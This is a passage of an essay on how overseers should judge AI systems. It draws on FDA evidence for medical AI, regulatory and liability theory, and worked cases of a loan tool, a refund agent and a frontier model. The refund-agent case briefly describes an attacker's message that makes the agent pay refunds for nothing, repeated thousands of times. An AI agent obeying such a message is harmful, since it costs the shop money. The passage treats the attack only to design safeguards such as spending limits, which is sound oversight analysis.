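The three kinds of evidence fit together well for a device with one job. A trial like MASAI can show that using AI in a certain way, at a certain level of accuracy, is good for patients. Because the trial links accuracy to results, the company can then use a quick accuracy test to check whether an update is still good enough. A change control plan commits the company to running that test, and monitoring shows whether the link still holds as patients and equipment change. Without the trial, the company can keep a device's accuracy constant for years without learning whether the device helps patients.

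A device's intended use determines which older device to compare it with, which scans to test it on, which changes are too large for the plan and which outcome to count. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. It may explain a blood test, write a school essay and check a contract.

The FDA's discussion paper says that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing. It considers a process modelled on how doctors qualify, in which a device is tested first for knowledge and safe behaviour, then in clinical conditions. One option for the clinical check is to run the device alongside doctors without letting it influence care. This second stage matters because Bean and colleagues found that people may do badly with a chatbot that does well alone. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical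 Devices* (2026) notes that products for patients may need stricter controls than products for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot mistakes.

Under this approach, the FDA would evaluate the finished medical product, not the general model inside it, according to Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). That restores an intended use, but the medical company may not control the model. An update by a model developer such as OpenAI or Google could change the product's advice overnight, and the medical company can't describe unannounced changes in its change control plan. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two partial remedies from the FDA's paper. Medical companies could use contracts and technical controls to detect and respond to updates, and model developers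 could voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA.

No company had been through such a process by June 2026, when the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device. Many people who ask a chatbot about their health use a general product, and the discussion paper leaves open which of these products the FDA would treat as medical devices. Researchers can still test one use in a trial, as they did with the assistant for clinical officers in Kenya. A good result there would support that use in similar clinics, but would be very weak evidence about the quality of the same model's advice on a contract.

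## Choosing what to judge in a given case

No overseer can run a trial for every use of a general-purpose model, so someone has to decide what to judge in each case. Two theories of regulation, both older than modern AI, set out conditions for that choice. One covers what rules should require of companies before anything goes wrong, and the other compares such rules with making companies pay for the harm they cause.

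### What a rule should demand

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three kinds of rule. A technology-based rule requires firms to use particular equipment or methods. A performance-based rule sets a standard and lets firms decide how to meet it. A management-based rule requires each firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them, and usually requires it to follow the plan.

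Performance rules work when the government can cheaply measure what it cares about. Technology rules work when firms operate in similar ways and their methods rarely change. If neither condition holds, requiring firms to plan is usually the best option. Food safety is an example. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat may leave the factory before the results arrive, and food factories differ too much to follow one set of instructions. Regulators therefore made each factory identify the points where it could control contamination, set a limit at each one, and record whether it stayed within the limits.

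Most general-purpose AI seems to belong with food, because its possible harms are too varied to measure cheaply and developers change their methods constantly. Coglianese and Crum (2025) draw this conclusion in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that a guardrail is useful only if someone knows where the road goes, so they would rather make companies keep AI on a leash by looking for possible harms, testing for them and monitoring the system in use. They make an exception for narrow tools such as AI-assisted car brakes, which they say should pass the same test as any other brakes.

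They cite studies in which planning rules reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. They accept the main objection, that firms may "go through the motions" unless someone audits them. This was a problem in the early years of the food rules. The FDA inspected fish processors once a year and usually looked at one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. After three years, most processors' plans still didn't comply. Meat plants had government inspectors on site all the time, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good.

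Coglianese and Lazer also point out that regulators let firms write the plans because firms know their own hazards best, but that a firm can most easily leave out the hazards that only it can see.

### Rules before harm, or payment after it

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, so it is a way of judging by results. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with safety rules on four points: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each approach costs to run.

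Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out how the first three interact. A company that faces only liability will choose the spending on precautions, x, that minimises:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here x is what the company spends on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident, h is the harm it would do, q is the chance that someone sues, and y is what the company owns. Society would prefer the company to minimise x + p(x) × h. Suppose a fault would do $10 million of harm, spread so thinly that the chance of a lawsuit is only one in ten. The company will take precautions as if the harm were $1 million. If a company worth $100 billion could cause $1 trillion of harm, it will act as if the harm were $100 billion, even if a lawsuit is certain.

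A rule avoids this problem, but a regulator who can't observe each company's risk has to set one standard for all of them. That standard will be too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Using both a rule and liability is best unless liability is very weak. Liability then pushes the riskier companies beyond the minimum, so the minimum can be lower than it would need to be under a rule alone.

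Liability is cheaper to enforce than regulation, particularly under the negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell points out that courts examine a company's conduct only after harm occurs, so they have fewer cases than regulators and can look at each more closely. The negligence rule therefore judges procedures, but only after a bad result. Strict liability judges results alone, because a company pays for harm however careful it was.

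*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues for strict liability as the main way to control AI risk, because AI companies understand their systems better than regulators do. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to invent new precautions, whereas under negligence it only has to adopt established ones. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) also proposes strict liability for catastrophes caused by the most powerful models.

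Because no company could pay for the largest disasters, Weil would have courts award punitive damages after near misses. In one example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If the court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that gives each an extra $20 million. Weil would also require companies to buy insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models.

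The main objection, which Weil concedes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, is that there may be too few near misses. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with ten, only ten times that amount. A court would also have to estimate the 0.2%. If the true figure were 0.02%, the right penalty would be $200 million instead of $2 billion. Weil replies that regulators need similar estimates and must make them earlier, with less information. That is true, but a regulator can require a precaution that is worth its cost at either figure, whereas a court has to choose an amount.

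By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. This would make developers' legal position clearer, and the proposal includes safeguards against lenient certifiers. But nobody has yet shown that such procedures prevent harm, so it seems too early to give up the financial incentive that liability creates in exchange for them.

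### Five questions, three cases

These theories and the hospital evidence suggest five questions for an overseer:

- How often does the harm occur? Common harms can be counted, but rare ones have to be looked for in tests.
- Can it be undone? If so, the overseer can afford to wait for results.
- Can results be attributed and compared? Someone has to connect the harm to the system and estimate how much would have happened anyway.
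- Is there evidence tying the procedure to the result? Aspirin after a heart attack has such evidence, and most AI safety procedures don't.
- Can someone independent check the measure?

Here are rough answers for an AI tool that screens loan applications, a shop's customer service agent that can pay refunds, and a frontier model that might help someone cause mass casualties.

| | Loan tool | Refund agent | Frontier model |
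|---|---|---|---|
| How often? | Often | Small errors often, large thefts rarely | Hardly ever, if at all |
| Can it be undone? | Usually, if found soon | Small errors yes, thefts often not | No |
| Attributed and compared? | Only for people who got loans | Mostly, from payment records | No |
| Evidence for procedures? | Weak for leaving out race | Strong for a spending limit | Very little |
| Independent check? | Yes, with the lender's records | Yes, against bank records | Only with access to the company |

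### The loan tool

Suppose a lender refuses applicants to whom the tool gives a low score. It may turn down people who would have repaid, perhaps more often in one racial group. Most of the answers favour judging results. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that governments can easily see credit tools, because identifiable businesses use them for a definite purpose. A rule about procedures could easily fail here because, as Coglianese and Crum point out, a model that isn't allowed to use race can still discriminate through zip codes.

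A lender finds out only whether the people it lends to repay, so wrongly refusing someone never shows up as a bad result. The two theories also conflict. Coglianese and Lazer's conditions favour a performance rule, since results are fairly easy to measure. Shavell's conditions suggest that liability won't enforce that rule, because few applicants can tell that they were wrongly refused, so few will sue.

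A regulator could solve both problems by having the lender approve a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off. If 10% of one group and 5% of another default at the same score, the tool is underrating the second group. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 430 borrowers from each group, and about 65 of the 860 would default. If each default cost $5,000, the total would be $325,000, less the interest from the other borrowers. A large lender could afford that, though perhaps a small one could not.

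These results could take a year or more. In the meantime, the regulator can test each new version of the tool on old applications and compare refusal rates among people with similar incomes and debts. If the tool passes those tests but the sample shows that it underrates one group, the regulator should rely on the sample because it measures repayment directly.

### The refund agent

Suppose the agent pays 100,000 refunds a day, averaging $30, and 0.5% of them are mistakes. That is 500 mistakes a day, worth $15,000. The shop can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of refunds. Counting complaints would be misleading, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

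Then someone discovers a message that makes the agent pay $200 for nothing, and sends it 10,000 times in an hour. The shop loses $2 million, and nobody could have foreseen the loss from the agent's good record. Judging by results suits the agent's everyday errors but not the theft, so the answers conflict within a single case.

The overseer should therefore treat the theft and the agent's ordinary decisions separately, which Coglianese and Lazer allow for when different parts of a problem meet different conditions. The theft calls for a technology rule. If refunds never normally exceed $200,000 an hour, a program outside the model can freeze them at that point until a person has looked. The theft would then cost at most $200,000. Nobody needs a trial to show that a working limit caps the loss, and an inspector can test the limit by trying to exceed it. Results can then guide improvements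 in the agent's ordinary decisions.

Liability matters less here because the shop loses its own money and already has a reason to be careful. An agent that spends customers' money needs closer oversight, because if it wastes $30 for each of thousands of customers, hardly any of them will sue.

### The frontier model

For mass casualties, nearly every answer counts against waiting for results. Coglianese and Lazer's conditions favour management rules. Shavell's conditions conflict, because companies know more than regulators, which favours liability, but couldn't pay for the harm, which favours rules. The inability to pay should decide it, because it leaves companies with too little reason to use what they know to prevent the harm.

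Regulators can also reduce the gap in knowledge. Hadfield proposes a register through which developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested their most advanced models and what risks they know of. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly stop businesses from using it by suspending its registration. Suspension would do little to stop a criminal who had already downloaded a copy.

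The theory recommends judging procedures, but there is very little evidence that these procedures prevent catastrophes. An overseer should therefore give little credit for a well-written plan and more for procedures that produce evidence it can check, such as the number of planted attacks the company's monitoring caught. Tests of the system should set the minimum level of safeguards.

Test results sometimes conflict with other evidence. For example, a model might score below a danger threshold while staff who use it every day report that it solves harder problems than the test contains. The overseer should act on the more worrying evidence, but in ways that are easy to reverse, such as restricting access or delaying release. A month's delay does harm if the model would have helped medical researchers, so the overseer should also say which new test would resolve the conflict and set a deadline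 for running it.

### To learn, to investigate, to punish

How accurate a measure needs to be depends on what happens when it is wrong. If engineers use incident reports to look for faults, a misleading report wastes an afternoon. An inquiry costs much more and may damage a company's reputation, so a measure that triggers one should at least pick out problems better than chance. But the inquiry can still clear a company that did nothing wrong. A fine has no later check, except perhaps an appeal, so the evidence for it has to be strong enough to rule out luck, unequal risk and bad data.

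Suppose 10 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test flags 70% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. It will flag seven dangerous models and 38 safe ones. Fining the developers of all 45 would be wrong 84% of the time. Investigating them makes sense, because a flagged model is about three times as likely to be dangerous as one chosen at random. Hospital death rates are similarly useful as a reason to look more closely rather than as a verdict. The 155 models that passed still include three dangerous ones, so passing shouldn't exempt a model from other checks.

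Punishment can also make a measure less useful for learning. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm that studies its own operations has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million and a 10% chance of finding a problem that the regulator would force it to spend $2 million on. The firm would lose $100,000 on average, even before paying for the study, so it doesn't do the study.

Massachusetts avoided this by requiring firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, without requiring them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. This approach works when the changes also save the firm money. An AI company has less reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect strangers, so a purely voluntary approach would be too weak. Protecting companies that report their own faults, as in aviation,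 would work better, as long as the regulator still punished them for hiding a fault or leaving it unrepaired.

Under strict liability, the victim has to show that the system caused the harm, but not that the company was careless, because the payment is meant to compensate the victim rather than to blame the company.

### When the evidence disagrees

The US Department of Agriculture checks the safety plans of meat plants by testing samples of meat for salmonella. The samples are too few and the results too slow to replace the plans. But if a plant has perfect records and contaminated meat, its plan doesn't work, its records are false, or the meat was already contaminated when it arrived.

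An overseer can use contradictions in AI evidence in the same way. Suppose a loan tool passed its test, but borrowers default twice as often as it predicted. The overseer can repeat the test on recent applications whose results are now known. If the tool fails, the applicants or the economy may have changed, or the original test may have been too similar to the training data. If it passes, the fault may lie in how staff use it. For instance, they might be overruling its refusals.

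Results shouldn't always override other evidence. For example, a year without an attack doesn't refute a test showing that a model could help make a weapon.

Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a test, a review of procedures and a count of incidents each miss 20% of dangerous systems independently, fewer than 1% of those systems will get past all three. If all three checks rely on the same company's incomplete logs, they may miss the same 20%. Extra checks also raise more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 10% of safe systems, again independently, about 27% of safe systems will be flagged at least once.

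The choice also depends on how much work each check takes. METR's investigation of one question at one company took more than 27 weeks of staff time. In 2002, officials at the two largest meat inspection offices thought they might need five more years just to review every plant's plan. An overseer with many systems to watch should therefore run quick checks on all of them and save the slower ones for systems whose checks disagree or that could cause irreversible harm. For most loan tools, that might mean a full audit every few years. A frontier model needs all the available checks before release, because a contradiction found afterwards may come too late to act on.
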